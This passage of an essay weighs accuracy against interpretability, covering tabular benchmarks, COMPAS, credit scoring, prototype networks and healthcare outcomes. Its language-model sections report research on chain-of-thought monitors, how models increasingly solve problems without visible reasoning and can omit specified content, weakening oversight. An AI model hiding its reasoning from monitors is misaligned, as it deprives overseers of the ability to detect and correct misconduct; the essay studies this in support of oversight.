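The ranking at the top of these benchmarks has changed since 2025. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network already trained on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. The user supplies labelled rows and new rows together, and the network predicts the missing labels without further training, through a process nobody can read.

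The first of these models had a moderate lead over boosted trees, 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy according to *TabTune* (2025). In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a model called TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification tables, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees. TabPFN stayed ahead on average when the researchers corrupted the data in eight different ways, though in one of them the difference could have been due to chance.

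By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in TabArena's top ten was either a tabular foundation model or a system that automatically tunes and combines many models. The October leaderboards in *TabAbax* (2026) cover 41 methods on a different set of 142 tables. On the 98 classification tables, foundation models took the top eleven places. Across all 142 tables, the best method for each table had on average 8% less error than the leading model, 17% less than tuned LightGBM and 29% less than tuned linear models.

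EBMs are not on that second leaderboard, but they trailed boosted trees in 2025, and boosted trees now trail the foundation models by 2 to 4 points. Unless additive models have improved just as quickly, interpretable models now give up more accuracy on tables than before. The foundation models' lead over boosted trees is also about as large as the 1–3% tolerance that researchers typically use to define a Rashomon set, so on some tables an interpretable model that was in the set will have dropped out.

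On the 142 tables, tuned linear models have a worse average rank than tuned random forests (31.0 against 29.2), but a better one when high placings get extra weight (18.5 against 23.2). Linear models evidently do very badly on many tables and very well on a few. A developer can find out which kind of table they have by fitting a linear model, which takes seconds.

Foundation models may also help to build readable models. An additive model with 50 features has 1,225 possible pairs of features, and including too many would make it unreadable. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using a foundation model to pick out the combinations that matter. The final model would still be readable.

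### COMPAS and the three-rule list

A well-known comparison is between COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and a simple rule list that the CORELS algorithm produced from Broward County records. According to Rudin, the two had similar rates of correct predictions, false alarms and missed cases on the Broward data. INSEAD Knowledge likewise reports that COMPAS is no more accurate than a simple model based on age and criminal history.

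The short rule list has a practical advantage that accuracy tests don't measure. Rudin points out that people have to enter COMPAS's many factors by hand and sometimes mistype them. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with only the three entries the rule list needs. A defendant can also check those three entries and work out the prediction, which is impossible with a secret formula.

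This case is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS in Broward County, but weaker evidence about the trade-off in general. COMPAS may be a simple model whose workings are secret, in which case the test compared two simple models. The rule list also had an advantage because it learned from Broward records, whereas COMPAS's developers built it for use in many places. Finally, COMPAS is only one product, and showing that no opaque model could beat the rule list would require comparing the list with the best opaque models trained on the same records.

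Simple models that are equally accurate may give different explanations of why people are arrested. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) shows three additive models of the COMPAS data that have similar accuracy but "tell very different stories about the dataset". It also found that additive models with fewer features often did worse on the less common classes, a loss that an overall accuracy score can hide.

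### Credit scoring

Lenders have used readable models for decades, partly because they have to explain refusals. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to say why they turned an applicant down, according to INSEAD Knowledge. A scorecard adds up points for each answer on the application, so a lender can easily tell a refused applicant which answers lost the most points.

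At Fair Isaac, Hoadley's additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network, which suggested that lenders gave up nothing for this convenience. Later results have often been similar. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a loan-default model that was simple enough for an ordinary bank customer to understand and less than 1% less accurate than an equivalent opaque model.

The newest evidence is less favourable to interpretable models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods for predicting who defaults, on 14 data sets, and 27 methods for predicting how much of a loan the lender loses after a default, on seven data sets. Two recent foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. Their lead was largest on data sets with few examples or very few defaults.

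That last finding runs against the argument that scarce data favour simple models, which assumes that a model can learn only from the lender's own examples. A foundation model has already learned common patterns from vast numbers of other tables, so it needs fewer examples from the lender. Hoadley's colleague trained a neural network without such pretraining, so the old result is a poor guide to what would happen now.

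Baesens and colleagues still describe linear and logistic models as important reference points for banks and regulators. They also cite several readable methods, including additive models and improved trees, that often lose little accuracy. Lenders that want the most accurate scores have so far typically used boosted trees with a post-hoc explanation. A lender that switches to a foundation model may therefore be replacing one opaque model with another.

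### Images and prototype networks

No short list of rules about pixels can identify a bird or a tumour. INSEAD Knowledge generally encourages companies to start with simple models, but accepts that an opaque one may be the only feasible option for recognising images. Researchers who want some transparency have therefore modified the neural network instead of replacing it.

Their best-known design is the prototype network, which its developers summarised as "this looks like that". Suppose it has to name the species of a bird in a photograph. It works in four steps:

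1. The early layers divide the photograph into a grid of overlapping patches and describe each patch by a list of numbers.
2. The network compares every patch with a set of prototypes. Each prototype is the description of a patch from a real training photograph, such as the head of a particular blue jay.
3. For each prototype, it finds the most similar patch and gives it a score. If d is the distance between the two lists of numbers, the score is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The closer the match, the higher the score.
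4. It multiplies each score by a learned weight, adds up the results for each species and picks the species with the highest total.

Suppose the head in a new photograph scores 4 against a blue jay's head and the wing scores 3 against a blue jay's wing. If both weights are 1, blue jay gets 7 points. The network can show the matching patches side by side with their scores, and a person can check the addition.

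Training has three stages. In the first, the network adjusts its layers and prototypes so that each photograph contains a patch close to some prototype of its own species and none close to those of other species. The second stage replaces every prototype with the nearest real patch from the training photographs, so that people can look at it. In the third, the network relearns the weights for the last step.

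Rudin, whose group developed these networks, says they are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, though harder to train. In tests on 200 bird species, adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. That is much better than anyone has done with a short list of rules, but the loss would often be too large for someone willing to give up only one point.

The network for breast scans that Grote and Buchholz discuss belongs to this family. It first classifies the edge of a lesion, which radiologists use as a sign of cancer, and then uses the result to estimate whether the lesion is malignant. Radiologists marked the relevant areas in some of the training images, which helped the network avoid relying on healthy tissue. Its developers found that it classified edges no less accurately than an opaque network trained on the same images. A patient would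 care more about the accuracy of the final diagnosis, and about how the network compares with systems trained on far more scans.

Prototypes explain less than they appear to, because the model's opaque early layers determine what counts as similar. Two patches may look alike to a radiologist because of their shape, but the model might have matched them because of their contrast.

### Testing understanding with people

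In nearly all of these comparisons, researchers measured accuracy carefully but assumed that shorter models are more interpretable. They therefore counted a seven-rule list as interpretable and a random forest as opaque. Few have tested this assumption with users.

*Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* measured both the accuracy and the explainability of five common algorithms on four data sets, using people's ratings to measure explainability. The trade-off was much less gradual than the usual charts suggest, and it varied with the application. A 2022 experiment in two areas of public policy also tested what people could do with each model. Researchers asked participants to predict a model's output, identify its most important feature and rate their own understanding. Participants sometimes understood opaque models as well as interpretable ones, possibly because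 the additional information about the interpretable models confused them.

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested prediction on a larger scale. They showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without describing the algorithm. Participants then saw pairs of new posts and guessed which one the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

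The researchers expected people to succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions:

- It ranked posts by an idea that people already knew.
- It used a single idea instead of a mixture.
- It applied the idea as people would.

Consistent with this, participants did best on algorithms that met all three conditions and little better than chance on those that failed any of them. Some predictable algorithms used large language models, and some unpredictable ones only counted words.

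DARPA's chart cannot represent this result, because it places each type of model at one fixed level of explainability. But the experiment tested only whether people could predict an algorithm's output without seeing the algorithm. People who cannot guess the output of an algorithm that counts words can predict it perfectly once someone explains the rule, whereas explaining every weight in a language model would not help anyone predict its output. People who can predict a complex algorithm's output on typical posts may also be unprepared for unusual posts on which it behaves differently.

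Whether people understand a model also depends on its inputs, or features. A loan applicant can understand "We refused the loan because your income is below 40,000" but not "because your character score is too low", even if both come from the same short rule. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for measuring how understandable features are, developed using a sample of 1,440 people. Respondents rate how well they think they understand a feature and why it might matter to the prediction. People can be wrong about how much they understand, so a high score doesn't show that they would interpret the feature correctly.

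The same group then used the scores to build models in *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026). They used one data set about customers leaving a phone company and another for predicting from medical measurements whether someone smokes. Of the ten most useful features, they kept the five that people found easiest to understand, and they compared the resulting models with ones trained on the five most useful features. They report that accuracy stayed high, but they relied on their own judgment that the explanations improved and have not yet tested this with users.

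### Computing time and expert labour

Interpretable models can take longer to train than other simple models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, GOSDT took about 100 times as long as the standard method for growing decision trees, and symbolic regression used all the time the researchers allowed. They call this extra time an "interpretability tax", but they limited the training of each final model to five minutes on a single processor core. The extra time would hardly matter to a court that keeps the same model for years, though it might matter to a company that retrains its models every few minutes.

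Interpretable models can be faster to train and use than the most accurate opaque models. In *TabArena*, an EBM with standard settings trained in 4.7 seconds per 1,000 rows, while the tuned neural network at the top of the 2025 table took nearly two hours. The EBM made 1,000 predictions in 0.04 seconds, and the neural network took about 10 seconds. Tuning the EBM took 285 times as long as using the standard settings and reduced its gap with the best method only from 16.0% to 14.4%.

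The need for expert labour is probably a bigger drawback of interpretable models than lost accuracy, and the benchmarks don't measure it. Radiologists had to mark scans for the breast-lesion network, and someone has to survey users before a developer can choose features those users understand. In benchmarks, every method uses the same finished table of data, so the results also leave out the benefits of expert work, such as the engineers' corrections to the data in Rudin's New York project.

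## What it costs to keep language models understandable

With a table of data, a developer can train an interpretable model and an opaque one and compare their accuracy. Large language models do work that no list of rules or additive formula can do, such as translating a contract or writing a program. There is therefore no interpretable model to compare them with, and nobody can directly measure how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable. Developers who want to understand a language model have to build or run the neural network differently, which makes it less capable, more expensive to compute or slower to answer.

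Language models are hard to understand largely because of how they learn. In pretraining, a model goes through a huge collection of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of

−log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next).

Developers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. The formula doesn't reward a model for being understandable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from this "much simpler and less interpretable process".

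### Setting most of the weights to zero

In an ordinary neural network, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to discourage this by leaving each neuron with only a few connections. They trained small language models on Python code in three repeated steps:

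1. The training algorithm adjusts the weights as usual.
2. It keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets all the others to zero.
3. It raises the share of zeros a little, until it reaches a target. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 survives.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, which they called a circuit. To find it, they switched off neurons and other components by fixing each one at its average value, and kept only those the task needed. Measured by number of connections, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, which showed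 that the model depended on it.

One task was to close a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it, single or double. The whole circuit has nine connections, and a person can follow every step. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Near the end of the network, a component uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type.

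Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting this error from the circuit is better evidence that the researchers understood the model than the circuit's small size is.

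Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of comparable capability. Some of the extra computing is due to immature methods, such as training that leaves many neurons inactive, but the researchers attribute much of it to "fundamental constraints". They think it will be infeasible to build a leading model this way.

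Gao and colleagues measured the kind of trade-off that DARPA's chart only sketched. Among models with the same total number of weights, those with more weights set to zero had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. But when they made the model larger without adding nonzero weights, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank. They have not yet kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while leading language models have many billions.

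It is less clear how much the extra computing improves understanding. The tasks were simple, and the three circuits that the researchers studied by hand looked simple too. Each took a researcher about a day. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex things that can't be described simply, in which case even unlimited computing would not make the models understandable.

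A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. But one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining the weights separately doesn't explain what they do together.

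Another option is to train a sparse model as a guide to an ordinary one, which then loses no capability. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the ordinary model's internal signals into those of the sparse model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The sparse model is a post-hoc explanation, so, as Rudin objects, it may not describe what the ordinary model does. Translating changes and checking their effects at least tests the explanation, which comparing the two models' outputs would not do.

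### Giving parts of the model names in advance

Gao and colleagues had to wait until after training to work out what each neuron meant. In a concept-based language model, the developer decides before training what some parts should mean. Opaque layers first score how strongly each concept on a list applies to the text, and the model then computes its output from a weighted sum of those scores.

Suppose such a model sorts a company's emails. It gives one email a score of 3 for "complaint" and 2 for "mentions a refund". The weights linking these concepts to the billing team are 1 and 2, so the concepts contribute 3 and 4 points. A person can check the addition, or set one score to zero and see whether the email would still go to billing.

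A model may need only a few dozen concepts to sort emails, but it needs far more to write them. The concept scores would have to capture everything that affects the next word, including grammar, tone and the spelling of the customer's name. If the list of concepts leaves something out, the model predicts less well unless the developer adds a channel for information the named concepts don't cover. A wide channel restores the lost capability but lets much of the computation bypass the concepts. A long list of named concepts is therefore weak evidence that people understand a model. Measuring how much worse the model gets when the extra channel is closed would be more informative.

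The concepts' names can also mislead. As in a prototype network, opaque layers do the matching, so a score labelled "complaint" might partly respond to capital letters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes building the concepts in during training as a remedy, which does at least narrow the Rashomon set.

### Written reasoning and the monitorability tax

Most developers have left their models' internals opaque and relied on what the models write to understand them. Reasoning models, which now include the leading language models, learn to write a long text before they answer. This text helps them solve harder problems, so at first developers gained some insight into their models without giving up any performance.

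Insight into a model's reasoning matters most for oversight, where a monitor, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and flags signs of mistakes or misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability, one of the looser kinds of understanding, as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour.

OpenAI tested monitorability with 13 evaluations in 24 settings. In some, it changed part of a task, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell from the written reasoning why the model's answer had changed. In others, it used problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires one of a few theorems, and checked whether the monitor could tell which one the model had used. In a third group, the monitor had to predict something about the result, such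 as whether a program cheated on its tests.

The score, called g-mean², is in its basic form

share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared.

A monitor that caught 80% of the cheating and cleared 90% of the honest work would score 0.72, while one that flagged everything would score 0 because it would clear none of the honest work. In almost every setting, monitors that read the written reasoning did substantially better than monitors that had access only to actions and final answers.

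OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. To test how size affected this, it trained models whose pretraining computing varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same further training, and ran each one with different amounts of reasoning. A larger model does more computing for every token it writes, so more of its thinking can happen where nobody can read it. A small model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a large one that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor. But the longer reasoning needed more computing each time someone used the model. OpenAI calls this extra computing a monitorability tax.

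These invented figures show how it works:

| | Computing per answer | Problems solved | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1 unit | 60% | 0.5 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 3 units | 64% | 0.6 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 3 units | 61% | 0.8 |

A developer who replaces the first option with the third uses two extra units per answer and loses no capability. But using those two units to let the large model reason for longer would have raised the share of problems solved by 3 percentage points. OpenAI also calls this loss of capability a "monitorability tax", and describes it as small.

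The real tax may be larger for some users, because OpenAI didn't count the longer wait for an answer. It also trained each size of model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the pattern. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and programming, so the tax might differ in other kinds of work.

A developer can also limit the extra computation by questioning a model further only when something looks suspicious. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning. This made monitoring more accurate, particularly when the original reasoning was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question, without its reasoning.

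### Doing more without writing it down

In late 2025, language models' written reasoning looked fairly easy to monitor. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on both. OpenAI found in its own tests that more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, did little harm to monitorability.

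The 2026 results are less encouraging. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes in that reasoning, since both abilities should make monitoring harder. Lower perplexity after pretraining and some changes to the network's design increased how much models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what they wrote in it. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

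Unlike the monitorability tax, this trade-off comes from ordinary progress in pretraining. Perplexity is the standard measure of that progress, and a developer who lowers it also makes the model's written reasoning less necessary. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that lower perplexity goes with less need for written reasoning, and asked all the leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models. Developers can make the problem worse by choosing designs that do more computing before each token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, warned that people would see less of a model's reasoning if it reasoned in long lists of numbers instead of words, even if nobody trained it to hide anything.

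The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes. Ward, Gould and Woodruff had found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models could complete without written steps doubled roughly every year. If the two measurements are comparable, going from 6 minutes to 40 at that rate would have taken almost three years.

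These figures measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, though it may still write it out when it has the chance. If a model has to write to solve a problem, some of the work must appear in the text, where a monitor can read it. Harmless-looking text is weaker evidence that nothing else went on if the model could have solved the problem without writing.

AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test measured what models can do under explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary use. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, which it took as good news for oversight.

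In the institute's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

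### Whether written reasoning is worth paying for

If a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect what the model computes, a developer who gives up performance to preserve that reasoning may gain only the appearance of understanding. The model could compute an answer in its opaque layers and then generate plausible steps leading to it.

OpenAI's evaluations address part of this objection, because a text can help someone predict what a model will do even if its account of the computation is incomplete or incorrect. There is also reason to expect a reasoning model's text to help. Training rewards the model for reaching good answers and so favours text that contributes to them, whereas an explanation written afterwards for a reader doesn't contribute to the answer.

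The reply works better for overseeing many cases than for explaining one. A monitor that scores 0.72 may prevent a great deal of harm, but a person who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer can't tell whether the text is misleading in that case. The score also varies with the subject. OpenAI found very low monitorability on a task designed to reveal whether models were reasoning about how to please the user, which is one of the things a user might most want to know.

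Developers may be able to buy back some of what they lose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information:

uncertainty about the output − uncertainty about the output after reading the reasoning.

Suppose eight answers seem equally likely, and the text narrows them to two. The uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, so the text has provided 2 bits of information. Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and it improved all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

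The method doesn't train the model against a monitor. Such training could teach the model to write text that merely looks innocent. But a text can be informative about an answer without giving the reasons for it. For example, "The answer is 12" fully reveals the output but doesn't explain it. However, Bakker and Anwar report that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which suggests that their models were not simply stating the answer earlier.

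### Who pays when developers compete

A developer who keeps a model understandable pays for the extra computing and passes some of the burden on to customers through higher prices or longer waits. Much of the benefit goes to other people, because an accident that a monitor prevents might have harmed someone who never used the model.

Suppose two companies sell programming assistants, and keeping the reasoning easy to monitor adds 30% to the cost of each answer. Neither company loses customers to the other if both pay this "monitorability tax", but a company that pays it alone has to charge more or earn less, and its rival gains. Each may therefore want both to pay but still refuse to go first. Weight-sparse models are too expensive for any company to sell in competition with ordinary models, but the monitorability tax looks small enough for competitors to pay together, provided each can tell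 whether the others are paying.

Developers need common measurements to do that. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so that other developers can use them. Pachocki has published OpenAI's perplexity figures. He acknowledges that they show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but he thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more.

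Pachocki has also warned against "a race into unmonitorability", according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, though his own company, OpenAI, is in that race. Constantin notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that safety researchers now say OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. A developer can want readable reasoning and still release a model with less of it, if the changes that make the model more capable also make it less reliant on written reasoning.

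Constantin reports that the EU's code of practice for AI developers implements the paper's request as a filing to the EU's AI Office. Regulators learn from the filing how much monitorability a new model has lost, but the developer can still release it. A rule that required a minimum level would impose the same burden on every company it covered, but companies outside its reach could gain an advantage by avoiding that burden. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki calls for international coordination as well as stronger safeguards.

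Developers learn how well a model behaves partly by reading its reasoning. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Companies might argue that if newer models behave better, there is no need to give up performance to keep them understandable. A well-behaved model does need less monitoring, but as its reasoning becomes less informative, developers also have less evidence that they can safely stop making that trade-off.

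## Whether an accuracy score measures performance

Most of the losses described so far are differences between scores. A hospital needs fewer patients to die, rather than a higher score, and replacing a model with one that scores two points lower may or may not cause more deaths. Fazelpour argues that people who discuss the trade-off often overlook this and assume that a trade-off between two properties of a model is also a trade-off between the values behind those properties. On that view, anyone who picks the less accurate model gives up some correct decisions in return for trust or fair procedure.

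Fazelpour argues that a trade-off between a model's properties need not be a trade-off for the people it affects. Giving up some accuracy on recorded answers can lead to better decisions. Interpretability can also fail to serve its purpose. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had made them, although using a simple tree was meant to win their trust. A developer who had given up accuracy to use that tree would have lost trust as well.

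This is a claim about what can happen, and Fazelpour accepts that real conflicts between values remain. Whether a higher score brings a benefit in a particular case depends on several assumptions:

- The recorded answer is what people care about.
- Every error does the same amount of harm.
- The score will hold where and when people use the model.
- Predicting an outcome well is enough to know whom to help.

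Even if all four are true, a doctor may ignore a correct warning or follow a wrong one.

### When the recorded answer is a stand-in

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to decide whom to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile.

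The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and it didn't use race. As a forecast of cost, it treated Black and White patients about equally. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Sick Black patients received less care, for reasons that probably included poverty, distrust and discrimination. They cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Predicting costs accurately therefore meant underestimating how ill Black patients were.

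Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. The 3% of patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for a model trained to predict active chronic conditions. Someone scoring the two on cost would have preferred the cost model, even though Black patients made up 14.1% of its top group and 26.7% of the other model's. Such a choice was a realistic danger, because the Society of Actuaries had measured accuracy by cost prediction when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms. *Representational Veracity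 in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check of validity would also have passed the cost model, since cost is easy to measure reliably.

An interpretable model trained on costs would have had the same fault. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with patients' health records, which they could have done however opaque the algorithm was.

Courts have a similar problem. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that rearrest is a poor record of reoffending, because it also depends on what people report and where police patrol. COMPAS and the short rule list from Broward County may predict arrests equally well without either predicting crime well.

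Sometimes the recorded answer depends partly on convention. Banks often count a customer as defaulting after three months of missed payments, but they could reasonably switch to four if economic conditions changed. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, saw little point in fitting a model very closely to a definition that might not last.

### When some errors are worse than others

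Plain accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as one error each. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and missing an ill patient is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Harm is therefore the number of false alarms plus ten times the number of misses.

| | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 94% | 420 |
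| Interpretable model B | 85 | 15 | 75 | 91% | 225 |
| No model, no alarms | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Model A with a lower alarm threshold | 88 | 12 | 70 | 91.8% | 190 |

Model A is three points more accurate than model B, but its errors do almost twice as much harm. Model B would do less harm even if a miss were only 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Labeling every patient healthy would be nearly as accurate as using model B, because most patients are healthy.

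This doesn't vindicate the interpretable model, as the last row shows. Many models produce a probability, and someone then chooses the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. The threshold that gives the fewest errors is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the hospital should raise an alarm whenever

10 × probability of illness > probability of health,

which means at any risk above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Model A may have missed 40 patients only because its threshold was too high. With a lower threshold it might beat model B, or it might not, depending on how well it distinguishes patients with a 5% risk from those with a 15% risk. The accuracy score can't settle this, because at a 50% threshold both kinds of patient count as healthy.

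Hand called weighting all errors equally an arbitrary choice that is probably seldom appropriate. He and a colleague had found that most studies comparing such models did this. But weighting errors properly doesn't always favour simple models. In *Comment*, a reply to Hand, Friedman (2006) noted that a model can achieve the lowest possible error rate with badly wrong probabilities, as long as it puts each case on the correct side of the classification threshold. Where people need the probabilities themselves, or a ranking of cases, he expected flexible modern methods to do distinctly better than older ones, even if their error rates were similar. A better measure could therefore widen the measured performance gap between an opaque model and an interpretable one.

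People often don't know how much worse one kind of error is, or disagree about it. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, recommended comparing models across every possible weighting, using a method called cost curves that he had developed with Chris Drummond. For each model, the method plots

miss rate × w + false-alarm rate × (1 − w),

where w is the share of the harm that misses would cause if the model got every case wrong. In the example, that would mean 1,000 units of harm from misses and 900 from false alarms, so w is about 0.53. The lines for models A and B, at their original thresholds, cross where w is about 0.2. A hospital could then choose B without agreeing on an exact weighting, provided everyone put w above 0.2. On a set of Japanese credit applications, Holte found that a tree with a single question had lower costs than a full decision tree when w was above roughly 0.45,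 and higher costs when it was below.

Mistakes in the labels also matter more when one kind of error is worse than another. Hand showed that randomly swapping a small share of the labels moves the probabilities a model learns towards 50%. This does no harm at a threshold of 50%, because every case stays on the same side. But if 5% of labels are wrong and the hospital raises alarms at 9%, a patient whose real risk is 4.5% will appear to have a risk of 9%, so the hospital will raise many alarms that it didn't intend.

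### When the score doesn't carry over

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. As Caruana (2017) recounts, neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers decided that the networks weren't safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. Another method, which learned readable rules, had learned one that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma.

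Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often in the data. Doctors considered them to be in great danger, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. The treatment reduced their risk of death, and a hospital that used the rule to send them home would have withheld the treatment that made the rule true. Testing on held-out records couldn't expose the problem because doctors had treated those patients the same way, so a model that learned the rule would have scored higher.

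Caruana returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), where a modern additive model revealed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. According to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned these patterns too, without anybody knowing. The abstract adds that the new models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, and that people can edit them. Removing the asthma effect would probably lower the model's score on old records while making it safer, which is the kind of case Fazelpour has in mind.

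The asthma case is strong evidence that a model can score well and still have learned a dangerous rule. It is weaker evidence for choosing one type of model over another, because an additive model or a logistic regression can learn the same rule, though a doctor can notice it more easily in some models than in others.

Shortcut learning is a related problem, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer only in its own data. Suppose one hospital sends its sickest patients to a scanner that prints a small mark on each image. A network could learn to detect the mark, score well on held-out images from that hospital and fail elsewhere. Liu and colleagues mention worries about shortcuts as one reason people want explainable models.

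Even a model that doesn't rely on a shortcut may do much worse in a new place. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Another sepsis system's performance did carry over to a second location, but a buyer can't tell from a vendor's score whether a system's performance will carry over.

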